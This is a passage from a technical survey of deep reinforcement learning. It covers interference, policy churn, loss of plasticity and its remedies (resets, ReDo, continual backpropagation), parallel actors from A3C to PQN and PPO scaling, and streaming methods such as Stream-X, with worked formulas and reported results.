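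Fedus and colleagues divided each game into segments, one for each score. They trained the network on one segment at a time and measured the change in prediction error on every segment. In the resulting matrix, the entry in row $i$, column $j$ is the change in error on segment $j$ after training on segment $i$. The diagonal shows learning on the trained segment, and the other entries show whether that learning helps or harms predictions in the rest of the game.

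| Game | Effect of training one segment on errors in others | Did the second agent get much further? |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Errors fall almost everywhere | No |
| Qbert | Errors mostly fall, but rise in the opening segment | No |
| Montezuma's Revenge | Errors rise in every other segment | Yes |
| Breakout | Unpredictable, with the worst rises in earlier segments | Yes |

In Pong, what an agent learns at 3–2 still applies at 15–12, possibly because the game looks much the same at every score. In Montezuma's Revenge, the first five segments include picking up the first key and leaving the first room, and training on any of them made predictions worse on the other four. Breakout is more surprising because its screen changes little, yet training on later segments worsened predictions on earlier ones more than the reverse. Backward transfer measures the same effect across separate tasks.

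The sample is only four games, and the researchers chose two where Memento had worked and two where it hadn't. Still, the two measurements agree in all four, and the matrices do not depend on where an agent starts, so concentrated practice can't explain them. Interference occurred even though every agent in the study trained from a replay buffer, which ought to work like rehearsal. Fedus and colleagues suspect that replay didn't prevent it because the agent's learning keeps changing the data it generates.

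### Interference at every update

Policy churn, in which a single update changes the preferred action in about 10% of states, is interference on the shortest possible time scale. Schaul and colleagues estimate that a deep Q-network changes its preferred action about a million times in each state over the 10 million updates of a typical run. A network learning to classify handwritten digits changes its label for the average image only about ten times before training converges.

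Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, define churn as the change in a network's outputs on inputs that were absent from the training batch. For a small update on one state-action pair $(s,a)$, the value of another pair $(\bar s, \bar a)$ changes by approximately

$$\alpha \, \big[\nabla_\theta Q(\bar s,\bar a) \cdot \nabla_\theta Q(s,a)\big] \, \delta(s,a)$$

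where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\delta$ is the temporal-difference error. The bracket measures how far the two predictions depend on the same weights in the same way. In the two-weight model from the introduction, the gradient of the output is simply the input, so the bracket for examples A $(1,1)$ and B $(1,0)$ is 1. Suppose the weights are $(1,1)$, which fit A perfectly. The error on B is 2, and one step on B with a learning rate of 0.1 should move the output on A by $0.1 \times 1 \times 2 = 0.2$. It does, from 2 to 2.2. An input of $(0,1)$ would not move at all, because its product with B is zero. In a table of values every such product is zero, and so a table has no churn.

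In reinforcement learning these side effects feed back into training. For example, an update for room one might raise the estimated value of jumping in room three, making it the preferred action there. This raises the target for room two, so the next update trains room two towards a value that no experience supports. In agents with separate policy and value networks, churn in each network distorts the updates to the other. Tang and Berseth call this the chain effect.

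Their remedy, CHAIN, draws a second batch from the replay buffer at each step and penalises changes in the network's outputs on it:

$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{x \in B'}\Big[\big(Q_{\text{now}}(x) - Q_{\text{prev}}(x)\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $L_{\text{RL}}$ is the ordinary training loss, $x$ is a state-action pair from the second batch $B'$, $Q_{\text{prev}}$ is the network one update earlier, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A similar penalty applies to the policy network. CHAIN improved most of the agents tested, which included Q-learning, PPO and agents that learn offline from fixed data. The effect was especially large in big networks. With networks four times wider than usual, PPO controlling a simulated ant scored 3,014 after 10 million steps without CHAIN and 4,917 with it. Applying the penalty to the value networks of two common agents that have a separate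 policy network helped only slightly.

These gains can be consistent with the earlier finding that churn helps agents explore, because exploration apparently needs far less churn than deep Q-networks produce. Schaul and colleagues found that an agent gets most of the exploration benefit when it acts with a copy of the network refreshed about every 1,000 updates, so much of the churn could be removed before the agent explores too little.

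### A measure of forgetting without old tasks

Churn counts every change in the outputs, including changes that correct a mistake. Test scores mix forgetting with backward transfer, and in reinforcement learning the correct values change over time. *Forgetting Is Everywhere* (Sanati, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure that avoids the problems with both measures by training the learner on its own predictions.

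Take a forecaster that gives a coin a 70% chance of landing heads. Draw imaginary flips from that forecast and let the forecaster learn from them. A run of heads may push the forecast up and a run of tails may push it down, but the flips contain nothing the forecaster did not already believe, so the average forecast over many such trials should stay at 70%. If it drifts to 60%, the update rule has lost information. The propensity to forget is the size of this drift after $k$ updates:

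$$\Gamma_k(t) = D\big(q_t \,\|\, q^{*}_{t,k}\big)$$

Here $q_t$ is the learner's distribution of predictions about the future at time $t$, $q^{*}_{t,k}$ is its average distribution after $k$ updates on data it generated itself, and $D$ is a measure of distance such as the KL divergence.

Sanati and colleagues prove that exact Bayesian updating has zero propensity to forget, even if its model of the world is wrong. A Bayesian learner's parameters change with every observation, so parameter change alone does not imply forgetting. Gradient descent had a propensity above zero in every deep-learning setting they tested, including those with i.i.d. data, and the propensity jumped at task boundaries.

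They also tracked a deep Q-network as it learned CartPole, a small control problem in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The temporal-difference loss was low at first, rose while the agent was taking in new information, and fell as its knowledge settled. Forgetting followed the same course. The researchers conclude that the agent uses forgetting to balance new knowledge against old. The results from this one small problem are consistent with that conclusion, but also with a simpler explanation, that a network forgets more whenever it is changing quickly.

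Their finding that forgetting can be useful comes from supervised learning. They trained networks on a regression problem, varying either the optimiser's momentum or the number of weights, and compared average forgetting with how fast the training loss fell. The networks that learned fastest forgot a moderate amount. Those that forgot very little adapted slowly, and those that forgot a lot were unstable. The setting with the least forgetting therefore need not be the best one, even when the data never shift. But adding forgetting to a given learner might not speed it up, because momentum and network size affect many things besides forgetting.

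### How a network loses the ability to learn

An agent that forgets room one can relearn it, provided its network can still learn. *AltNet* (2025) defines a network as having lost this ability, called plasticity, if further training improves it less effectively than it would a freshly initialised network.

Gradient descent can cause this in several ways. Most of the networks in these experiments consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output the sum of their weighted inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise. If a unit's inputs are never negative and one large update makes all its weights negative, the unit outputs zero for every input. The gradient for its weights is then also zero, so gradient descent can't revive it.

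Learning can also slow and eventually stall because weights tend to grow during training. If scaling up the weights leaves a network's output unchanged, as it can in networks with normalisation layers, multiplying the weights by $c$ divides the gradient by $c$. *SingularClip* (2026) describes the result as a shrinking effective learning rate, $\alpha_{\text{eff}} = \alpha / \lVert\theta\rVert$.

Units can also become redundant. A layer of 256 units that produces only ten distinct patterns gives later learning only ten features to build on. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, found that dead units, growing weights and redundant units accompany plasticity loss but don't fully account for it. Dropout, which randomly switches units off during training, made plasticity loss worse without clearly worsening any of the three.

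Plasticity loss and interference can occur separately. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that deep Q-networks and Rainbow lost their ability to learn when they trained on Atari games in sequence. Replacing ReLUs with a variant called CReLU, which also passes on the negative part of each unit's weighted sum, reduced the loss of plasticity but did not eliminate interference.

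### Primacy bias and resets

An agent's first experiences can do lasting harm to its learning within a single task. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy method that trains a policy network and value networks from a replay buffer, to teach a simulated four-legged robot to run. After the agent had collected 100 transitions, they updated it 100,000 times on those transitions alone, then resumed normal training. The agent still hadn't recovered after nearly a million new transitions.

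Agents aren't trained that way in practice, so the researchers also tried nine updates per step. Agents often train on each transition several times so that they need less experience, and the number of updates per step is called the replay ratio. The agent performed poorly, but this could have been entirely because poor play produces poor data. To test this, the researchers gave the failed agent's buffer to a new agent with fresh weights, which improved quickly and approached the best possible performance. The buffer therefore held enough information to learn the task, and the old network had become unable to use it.

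Their remedy was to reset part or all of the agent's network to random weights at intervals while keeping the buffer. On 26 Atari games, resetting only the last layer of an agent called SPR every 20,000 steps raised its score from 0.38 to 0.48, where 1 is human performance. On a set of control tasks, resetting all of SAC's networks every 200,000 steps raised its score from 501 to 656. These scores average the middle half of the results, with each agent at its best settings. Performance collapsed at each reset, then recovered within a few thousand steps on tasks where the agent had already been doing well. On harder tasks, such as making a simulated humanoid run, performance rose above its previous level. Emptying the buffer as well as resetting the network hurt performance badly.

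Resetting a network does not show what had gone wrong in it, because a reset wipes out everything at once. Nikishin and colleagues describe the problem as overfitting to early data, but dropout and penalties on large weights, two standard defences against overfitting, did not achieve what resets did. Later researchers looked for the damage in individual units.

### Dormant neurons

Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, score each neuron by its average activation relative to the rest of its layer:

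$$s_i^{\ell} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{x}\,|h_i^{\ell}(x)|}{\frac{1}{H^{\ell}} \sum_{k} \mathbb{E}_{x}\,|h_k^{\ell}(x)|}$$

Here $h_i^{\ell}(x)$ is the output of neuron $i$ in layer $\ell$ on input $x$, and $H^{\ell}$ is the number of neurons in the layer. A neuron is dormant if its score is at or below a threshold $\tau$. If four neurons have average activations of 0, 1, 2 and 5, their scores are 0, 0.5, 1 and 2.5, and with $\tau = 0.1$ only the first is dormant.

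In deep Q-networks learning Atari games, the share of dormant neurons rose steadily. Dormant neurons stayed dormant, and removing them did not change the agent's play. To find the cause, Sokar and colleagues first trained an image classifier. With fixed labels, the number of dormant neurons fell over time, but when they shuffled the labels during training, it jumped at each shuffle. They then trained a deep Q-network on a fixed dataset, and the number still rose. When they also used fixed random targets, it fell. This suggests that the main cause is changing targets rather than changing inputs.

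Policy churn, by contrast, stays high even when the data doesn't change and the targets aren't bootstrapped, so a method that stabilises the targets may protect neurons but do little to reduce churn.

Dormancy also rose with the replay ratio, as did the failures Nikishin reported. To see whether it affected learning, Sokar and colleagues trained a network with many dormant neurons to imitate a well-performing agent. It got worse over time, while a new network kept improving on the same task. The two networks differed in more than their dormant neurons, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of dormancy. The researchers' remedy, ReDo (recycling dormant neurons), provides better evidence. It periodically gives each dormant neuron new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, which hardly changes the network's output but lets the neuron learn again. On 17 Atari games,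 deep Q-networks with ReDo benefited from higher replay ratios at which those without it collapsed.

### Continual backpropagation

Dohare and colleagues, who include Richard Sutton, work from the observation that a network learns well at first because its weights start small and random. Ordinary training supplies that randomness only once, so they replace a few units throughout training. Their algorithm, continual backpropagation, adds these steps to each gradient update:

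1. Update a running estimate of each unit's usefulness, $u_i \leftarrow 0.99\,u_i + 0.01\,|h_i| \sum_k |w_{ik}|$, where $h_i$ is the unit's output and $w_{ik}$ are its outgoing weights.
2. Set aside units that are too new to judge, since a replaced unit starts with a usefulness of zero.
3. Among the rest, replace a tiny fraction, choosing the least useful. Give each replacement random incoming weights and zero outgoing weights.

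The fraction is small enough that, in one of their networks, a layer of 512 units lost about one unit every 200 updates.

The first test of continual backpropagation used a long sequence of image-classification tasks, each of which required a network to tell two kinds of object apart. Later tasks were no harder than early ones, but an ordinary network's accuracy fell from as high as 88% on the first few tasks to about that of a linear model, or worse, by the 2,000th. Continual backpropagation prevented this decline.

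In their reinforcement-learning experiments, PPO had to make a simulated ant with eight joints move forward quickly. In one version, the friction of the floor changed every 2 million steps. Standard PPO did well until the first change and then got worse and worse. When friction stayed constant, PPO improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the ant failed in every episode. Most of the network's units had gone dormant, and the rest had become less varied. Researchers usually stop this kind of experiment at 3 million steps, so they would have missed the collapse.

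Part of the collapse came from Adam, the optimiser PPO normally uses. Adam scales each update by running averages of past gradients, and with the usual settings a sudden large gradient can produce an enormous update. Changing those settings made the collapse less severe. A penalty on large weights prevented it but kept the weights so small that the ant never settled into good behaviour. With continual backpropagation and a milder penalty, performance kept improving for all 50 million steps.

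Dohare and colleagues point out that the ant's collapse on an unchanging floor involved both forgetting and lost plasticity. The ant forgot how to walk, and it had lost so much plasticity that millions of further steps failed to teach it again. They preferred their own algorithm to ReDo. In a comparison they call preliminary, ReDo beat standard PPO but did worse than the weight penalty alone.

### Corrections since 2024

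Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, later confirmed that plasticity loss was pervasive in on-policy agents when the environment changed. Several remedies borrowed from other settings failed, and some did worse than no remedy. Only a class of methods they call "regenerative" worked consistently.

The dormant-neuron score has not proved reliable as a general diagnosis. *Measure gradients, not activations!* (2025) reports that ReDo has difficulty finding inactive neurons in BRO-net, a more recent architecture with normalisation layers and skip connections, and that resetting the neurons it does find does not restore learning. The paper proposes measuring the gradients that reach each neuron instead of its activity. *Stagnant Neuron* (2026) offers another indicator for teams of agents that learn together. In its experiments, ReDo performed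 better when it used stagnant neurons instead of dormant ones.

Network design also affects plasticity. In *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), large dense networks accumulated dormant neurons late in training while their gradients collapsed. Large sparse networks, which have many of their connections removed, kept learning without resets. Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *Neuroplastic Expansion in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead start with a small network and add to it during training.

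*Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn* (Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) connects plasticity loss to churn through the neural tangent kernel, the matrix of all the gradient products that appear in brackets in the churn formula. As a network loses plasticity, the rank of this matrix falls, meaning that the gradients for different inputs point in fewer independent directions. An update for one input then increasingly changes the predictions for others, so churn gets worse. In the extreme case, every gradient points the same way and the network can only shift all its predictions together. Reducing churn helps to keep the rank up. A fall in rank can contribute to both interference and plasticity loss, although the CReLU experiment showed that they can also occur separately.

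Researchers have not agreed on what causes plasticity loss. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) derives two mechanisms mathematically and proposes a way of weighting training samples to counter one of them, the weakening of gradients. But *AltNet* calls the precise cause unknown, and *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) still describes the causal mechanisms as unclear. Its experiments show that in PPO, the amount of randomness in the agent's actions, a factor specific to reinforcement learning, significantly affects how much plasticity the agent loses.

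Plasticity loss doesn't explain every failure either. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, trained SAC on three control tasks with added noise in the observations and actions. Methods that preserve plasticity helped on the two harder tasks, and their advantage grew with observation noise. Combining resets with layer normalisation was worse than resets alone at every level of observation noise. In the hardest settings, the main problem was unstable temporal-difference learning, so a collapsed score alone isn't enough to identify which failure caused it.

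### Which remedies are continual-learning tools

Some of these remedies belong to continual learning by origin and others only by resemblance.

| Remedy | Relation to continual learning |
|---|---|
| A second agent from the plateau (Memento) | Works like a separate-parameter method, with the score marking the task boundary |
| CHAIN | Resembles regularisation methods that hold a network's outputs near their old values |
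| Resets with a replay buffer | Amount to retraining from stored data |
| Continual backpropagation | Developed as a continual-learning method |
| ReDo | Proposed for reinforcement learning, but builds on continual backpropagation |

Memento is mainly a diagnostic tool because it needs a simulator that can start a game from any chosen position. CHAIN closely resembles a method that Zhizhong Li and Derek Hoiem published in 2017, which penalises a network for changing its predictions as it learns new tasks. Their method compares the network with the version that finished the old task, while CHAIN compares it with the version from one update earlier. CHAIN therefore needs no task boundary, but it slows drift without tying the network to any particular earlier skill.

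Resets are hard to use in continual learning because an agent needs stored data to relearn what a reset erases. The SPR and SAC agents in Nikishin's experiments kept every transition they had ever seen, so they could relearn from their whole history after a reset. Continual learning normally limits memory, which rules this out. A third agent, DrQ, kept only its latest 100,000 transitions and still gained from resets, so a complete history isn't essential. But an on-policy method such as PPO keeps almost no old data, and Dohare and colleagues note that a full reset would send it back to its starting point.

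Continual backpropagation avoids that by replacing only a few units at a time, but it does nothing to protect old skills. It estimates each unit's usefulness from recent data only. In the five-room game, a unit that matters only in room one could look useless after a long stretch in room five, and the algorithm might replace it just before the agent needs it again. Dohare and colleagues suggest tracking usefulness over a longer period to keep units that were valuable in the past.

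## Parallel actors and joint training

Parallel actors are copies of an agent that act in separate copies of the environment and train one shared network. Each copy's consecutive steps are still correlated, but the network learns from a mixture of the copies' situations. A long stretch in room five therefore does less harm if other copies are in rooms one to four at the same time.

### How A3C works

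Mnih, Badia and colleagues (2016) made the idea standard in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* with an algorithm called asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C). An actor-critic method trains a policy, the actor, using a value function, the critic. An action's advantage is how much better its outcome was than the critic predicted.

A3C ran on 16 processor cores of a single machine, with no graphics processor. All 16 threads share one set of weights, and each has its own copy of the game. Every thread repeats the same steps:

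1. Copy the shared weights.
2. Play five actions with them, or fewer if the game ends.
3. Work backwards through the rewards to get a return for each state visited, using the critic's estimate in place of the rewards that lie beyond the last step.
4. Subtract the critic's estimate from each return to get the advantage. Compute a gradient that makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and that moves the critic's estimates towards the returns.
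5. Apply the gradient to the shared weights without waiting for the other threads.

Suppose the five rewards are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, the critic values the state that follows them at 5, and the discount factor is 0.99. The return for the first state is $0.99^4 \times (1 + 0.99 \times 5) \approx 5.72$. If the critic valued the first state at 5, the advantage is 0.72, and the update makes the first action more likely.

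Each thread discards its experience after the update, so there is no replay buffer. A single update uses a few consecutive steps from one thread, so its data aren't mixed. The mixing happens across updates, because the next one probably comes from another thread in another part of the game. This is like alternating between examples A and B in the two-weight model instead of finishing one before starting the other.

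Mnih and colleagues also built parallel versions of Q-learning and its on-policy relative, Sarsa. They gave the threads different amounts of random exploration, with final rates of 1%, 10% or 50% of moves, so that the threads would behave differently. A3C's policy is already random, and a bonus for randomness discourages it from settling on one action too early.

### What the Atari results show

Mnih and colleagues scored A3C on 57 Atari games, with 100% as human performance.

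| Agent | Training | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-network | 8 days, graphics processor | 122% | 48% |
| Deep Q-network with prioritised replay | 8 days, graphics processor | 464% | 128% |
| A3C | 1 day, 16 cores | 344% | 68% |
| A3C | 4 days, 16 cores | 497% | 117% |
| A3C with a memory network | 4 days, 16 cores | 623% | 113% |

A3C's best mean score across the games was a record, but prioritised replay had the best median, so A3C's lead came from very high scores in some games. No version of A3C reached 70 points in Montezuma's Revenge. Running parallel copies of the agent mixes the experience it gathers, but can't supply experience that no copy reaches.

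The timing results are better evidence that the mixing itself helps. If sixteen threads added only computing power, they should reach a given score at most 16 times faster than one thread. Averaged over seven games, one-step Q-learning was 24 times faster and one-step Sarsa 22 times, so both needed less data as well as less time. Mnih and colleagues attribute this to the threads reducing the bias of one-step methods. A3C was 12.5 times faster, which more computing power could explain.

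"Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning" suggests that replay would still be useful because it would let the agent learn from less experience, especially where running the environment takes longer than training the network.

In 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning gave the A3C paper its Test of Time Award, which honours a paper from the conference ten years earlier. In *Announcing the ICML 2026 Awards*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) cite the insight that parallel actors stabilise learning, and say that asynchronous reinforcement learning later played a major part in training language models.

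### From threads to thousands of copies

The asynchronous updates in A3C turned out to be unnecessary. In A2C, a synchronous version, all copies finish their few steps before the network is updated once on the combined batch. OpenAI reported in 2017 that its A2C did better than its asynchronous implementations, and that it had seen no benefit from the noise that asynchrony adds. This fits the view that A3C's stability comes from the variety of its data.

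IMPALA, which Lasse Espeholt and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2018, has actors send their experience to a central learner instead of computing gradients themselves. By the time the learner uses that experience, its policy has changed a little, so the data are slightly off-policy. To correct for this, IMPALA weights each step by the ratio of the action's probability under the learner's policy to its probability under the actor's, capped at a maximum. If the actor chose an action with probability 0.4 and the learner's policy now gives it 0.2, the step gets a weight of 0.5.

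Simulators such as Isaac Gym then moved the environments onto the graphics processor, where thousands of copies can run alongside the network. A large replay buffer is hard to accommodate in this setup because of the memory it needs. Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* that a buffer for the survival game Craftax would take about 30 gigabytes of the processor's memory.

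Their answer is the parallelised Q-network (PQN), a version of Q-learning with no large buffer and no target network. Many copies of the environment each take a few steps, the network trains on that batch, and the algorithm then discards it. The data differ from those in a replay buffer in a way that is easy to write down. Let $d^{\pi_t}$ be the state-visitation distribution of the policy at time $t$. At time $T$, the two methods sample from

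$$\text{full replay buffer: } \frac{1}{T+1}\sum_{t=0}^{T} d^{\pi_t} \qquad\qquad \text{PQN: } d^{\pi_T}$$

In the five-room game, this gives room five its full 18% of the data at $p = 0.95$, instead of the 11% in the mixed store.

Q-learning can diverge without a target network. PQN doesn't use one and relies instead on layer normalisation, which rescales the signals in each layer to a standard mean and spread. Gallici and colleagues prove that temporal-difference learning converges in a wide enough network with layer normalisation and a small penalty on the weights. The proof assumes the data come from a fixed distribution, or from a process that settles into one, so it doesn't cover an agent whose data keep changing as its policy improves.

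On ten Atari games chosen to represent the full set, PQN beat PPO and trained in 1 hour, compared with 2.5 hours for PPO. It matched Rainbow's median score roughly 50 times faster, as Rainbow takes about three days per game. PQN reached human level in 40 of 57 games and fell short mainly in those where exploration is hard. In Craftax, it scored 16% of the maximum after a billion steps, compared with 15.3% for PPO.

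Gallici and colleagues also tried adding a buffer of a million transitions to PQN. The final performance was the same, but training took about six times as long. For learning a single game, the buffer added no benefit beyond what the parallel copies already provided.

### Why more copies help

Suppose each round of training uses 1,024 samples, and successive samples within one environment have a correlation of 0.95. Samples $k$ steps apart then have a correlation of $0.95^k$. Averaging a run of $n$ such samples is only as precise as averaging a smaller number of independent ones:

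$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)0.95^{k}}$$

If the environments are independent of each other, their effective samples add up.

| Environments | Steps in each | Effective samples per environment | Effective samples in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 27 | 27 |
| 8 | 128 | 3.9 | 31 |
| 128 | 8 | 1.14 | 146 |
| 1,024 | 1 | 1 | 1,024 |

With the total fixed at 1,024 transitions, going from 1 environment to 8 adds almost no effective samples. At this correlation, a long run yields about one independent sample every 39 steps, and 128 steps per environment is already long by that standard. Going from 8 environments to 128 multiplies the effective samples by almost five.

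The calculation does not account for short runs relying more on the critic. After 8 steps the agent has to use the critic's estimate for the rest of the return, while after 128 steps it has observed much more of the actual reward. Experiments are needed to determine whether the gain in variety outweighs the extra bootstrapping.

### The test with PPO

In *The Impact of On-Policy Parallelized Data Collection on Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks*, Mayor, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained PPO on ten representative Atari games for 100 million steps, with five random seeds. They compared the default of 8 environments, each run for 128 steps between updates, with 128 environments, each run for 8 steps. The agent performed better with 128 environments, and its experience covered a wider range of states.

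Collecting more data per round improved performance, whether the extra data came from more environments or longer runs, but adding environments helped more. The pattern also held in two games with randomly generated levels and three simulated robot tasks.

They then looked for the signs of damage that accompany lost plasticity. With more environments:

- the feature rank, which measures how many independent directions the network's internal representation uses, was higher;
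- fewer neurons were dormant;
- the weights stayed smaller, and extreme gradients were rarer.

These measurements are weaker evidence for variety than the comparison of scores, because in these runs adding environments also added data to each round. A larger batch gives a less noisy gradient, whatever the source of its data. Every run had 100 million steps in total, so more data per round meant fewer rounds of training, which may also do less damage to the network.

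PPO normally trains on each batch four times before discarding it. Mayor and colleagues found that training on it 8 or 16 times lowered performance, much as high replay ratios harm agents that learn from a buffer. Doubling the number of environments fully offset the loss at 8 passes. Fresh, varied data therefore lets an agent learn more from each batch before overfitting to it.

Q-learning gained much less. Increasing the parallel data for PQN hardly improved scores and improved the network measures only a little. The researchers suspect the loss function explains the difference, but they did not test that. PQN and PPO gather their data in much the same way, so the benefit of variety must depend partly on how the algorithm uses it.

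### Joint training without a memory

Joint training, also called interleaved training, is the continual-learning counterpart of parallel actors. Researchers usually treat its performance as an approximate upper bound for continual-learning methods, since a jointly trained model has no earlier task to forget.

Running parallel actors is joint training when different copies run different tasks. Espeholt and colleagues, for example, trained a single IMPALA agent on 30 tasks at once, with the actors divided among them. With one game, the likeness is looser, because the current policy determines the mixture of experience, whereas in joint training a researcher fixes the mixture of tasks in advance. Suppose 128 copies play the five-room game and spend equally long in each room they reach. At $p = 0.5$, about 66 copies are in room one at any moment and 4 are in room five. At $p = 0.95$, about 28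 are in room one and 23 in room five. The copies remove most of the correlation between successive samples, but the mixture the network trains on still shifts as the agent improves.

Like rehearsal, parallel actors put varied examples into a batch, but they don't store past examples to replay. In the general scheme for continual learning, they broaden the training set $Tr_i$ and leave the memory $M_{i-1}$ empty. An old situation therefore stays in training only as long as some actor keeps encountering it.

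In the five-room game this is enough to protect room one, since every attempt starts there. But if the game saves the agent's progress and never returns it to a room it has passed, all 128 copies eventually reach room five, and the network can forget room one just as a single agent would. Adding a thousand more copies would not prevent this. The same happens if the environment changes in every copy at once, such as when evening falls in the taxi agent's city.

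### When the copies move together

Parallel copies of an environment can stay synchronised even when the environment's rules never change. Bharthulwar, Tao and Su (2025) found in *Staggered Environment Resets Improve Massively Parallel On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* that the usual practice of resetting all environments at the same moment destabilises PPO when each round of training uses only a short run of steps.

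If an agent spends 200 steps in each of the five rooms, all copies start together, and each round uses 8 steps, the network trains on room one for 25 rounds in a row, then on room two for 25 rounds, and so on, however many copies there are. Bharthulwar and colleagues instead stagger the environments, starting and resetting them at different points in the task so that each batch covers every stage. In demanding simulated robotics tasks, agents trained this way needed less data, trained faster and finished with higher scores. They also benefited more from additional environments.

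Even a weak correlation between the copies can greatly reduce the effective sample size. In the calculation with 128 environments, if a tenth of the variance is common to all of them and does not change over the 8 steps, the effective sample size falls from 146 to about $1/(0.1 + 0.9/146) \approx 9$, and no number of copies could raise it above 10.

The number of copies is therefore a poor guide to how well a system is protected, although researchers keep increasing it. *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (2026) scales PPO to a million copies.

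### Learning from a single stream

A robot in a house or an agent deployed on one device has no copies running in parallel, so it meets one situation at a time. It also often lacks the memory for a large replay buffer. Early reinforcement-learning algorithms such as Q-learning were designed for this setting. They learn from each transition as it arrives and then discard it, but they usually fail with deep networks.

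Elsayed, Lupu and colleagues (2024), in *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works*, call this failure the stream barrier and measure how general it is. They cut the buffers of the deep Q-network, PPO and SAC to a single transition and also ran two classical algorithms with deep networks, on 58 Atari games and 50 control tasks. They tried 30 settings for every algorithm and kept the best for each task, but median performance was still close to that of a random agent. The classical actor-critic diverged on 35 of the 50 control tasks. PPO, SAC and the deep Q-network began to learn again with larger buffers, but small and moderate buffers were not enough.

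Their recipe, Stream-X, has three parts:

- **Normalised signals.** Running averages rescale the inputs and rewards, so that one unusual observation or large reward doesn't dominate.
- **Stable representations.** The network uses layer normalisation, and 95% of its weights start at zero. Each update then touches fewer shared connections, which may reduce interference early in training.
- **Controlled updates.** An optimiser limits how far any weight can move in one step.

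The optimiser divides each proposed change $u_t$ by a slowly decaying record $m_t$ of the largest recent change to the same weight:

$$m_t = \max\{|u_t|,\ \beta m_{t-1}\}, \qquad \text{change in the weight} = \frac{\alpha\, u_t}{m_t + \varepsilon}$$

Here $\beta$ is slightly below 1 and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Because $m_t$ is never smaller than $|u_t|$, no weight moves by more than the step size $\alpha$. RMSProp, an optimiser that, like Adam, scales updates by an average of squared gradients, can move a weight by about 32 times $\alpha$ when a large gradient follows many small ones. Such jumps contributed to the collapse of the simulated ant in the experiments of Dohare and colleagues.

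Most Stream-X algorithms also use an eligibility trace, a fading sum of recent gradients that lets a reward adjust the predictions made before it. With Elsayed and colleagues' settings, a gradient's weight in the sum falls to a tenth after ten steps, so the trace is far too short to preserve old skills.

With each algorithm's settings fixed across all tasks, Stream-X often performed about as well as methods that use buffers. The buffered methods still do better in control, where SAC or PPO had the best score on 31 of the 50 tasks. But the streaming agents can run where the others can't. One learned Pong from the screen on a microcontroller with 512 kilobytes of memory, raising its win rate from about 45% to 97% over 500,000 steps. Another learned to hold a given heading on a physical four-legged robot, over 11 hours in a laboratory where people came and went and daylight faded.

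### Adapting or remembering

Elsayed and colleagues also tested Stream-AC, their actor-critic version, in a changing environment. A simulated ant walked on a floor that switched between high and very low friction every 2 million steps, for ten periods, with no signal to the agent when it switched. Stream-AC recovered after every switch. Each time a floor type returned, it ended the period doing at least as well as it had the time before. SAC, with a buffer of a million transitions, learned to walk on the first floor, collapsed at the first switch and never recovered. PPO did not collapse in the same way, but it didn't improve as steadily as Stream-AC.

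Old data in SAC's buffer could explain the first collapse, since most of the stored transitions came from the previous floor, but not why SAC still failed after the buffer had filled with new experience. Smaller buffers helped in some periods but didn't solve the problem. Elsayed and colleagues therefore leave open whether Stream-AC's advantage comes from having no buffer, the stabilising recipe, or both.

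The results also do not show that Stream-AC remembered anything. An agent that kept its skill on the slippery floor and one that lost it and quickly relearned it could produce the same scores at the end of each period. The experiment therefore provides good evidence of plasticity but little evidence about stability.

Later work has made streaming agents less dependent on the rest of the recipe. Sharifnassab, Elsayed and colleagues (2026), in *Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning*, choose how much the network's output should change and work out the step size that achieves it. To close a fraction $\eta$ of the temporal-difference error, the step size is

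$$\alpha_t = \frac{\eta}{\lVert \nabla_w V(s_t) \rVert^2}$$

In the two-weight model, the gradient for an input of $(1,1)$ has a squared length of 2, so closing half the error takes a step size of 0.25. For an input of $(10,10)$, the squared length is 200, and the same step size would change the output by 50 times the error. The formula gives 0.0025 instead. For the policy, the method sets a typical size for the change in the probability of the chosen action.

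On the simulated ant, the new agent scored 5,513 against 4,898 for Stream-AC, and on a humanoid it scored 6,227 against 4,920. When the researchers removed reward scaling, Stream-AC's score on the ant fell to 558, while the new agent's stayed at 5,423. They compared against the original Stream-AC. Elsayed and colleagues have since changed its optimiser, so the gap may now be smaller.

Interference remains a problem for this method. When the gradient at the current state is small, the method takes a large step, which can cause large, unintended changes to predictions for other states. Sharifnassab and colleagues tried a safeguard against this, but it did not help on their benchmarks. A batch from many parallel copies would include some of those other states, whose gradients could counteract the changes, but a single stream provides only the current state.

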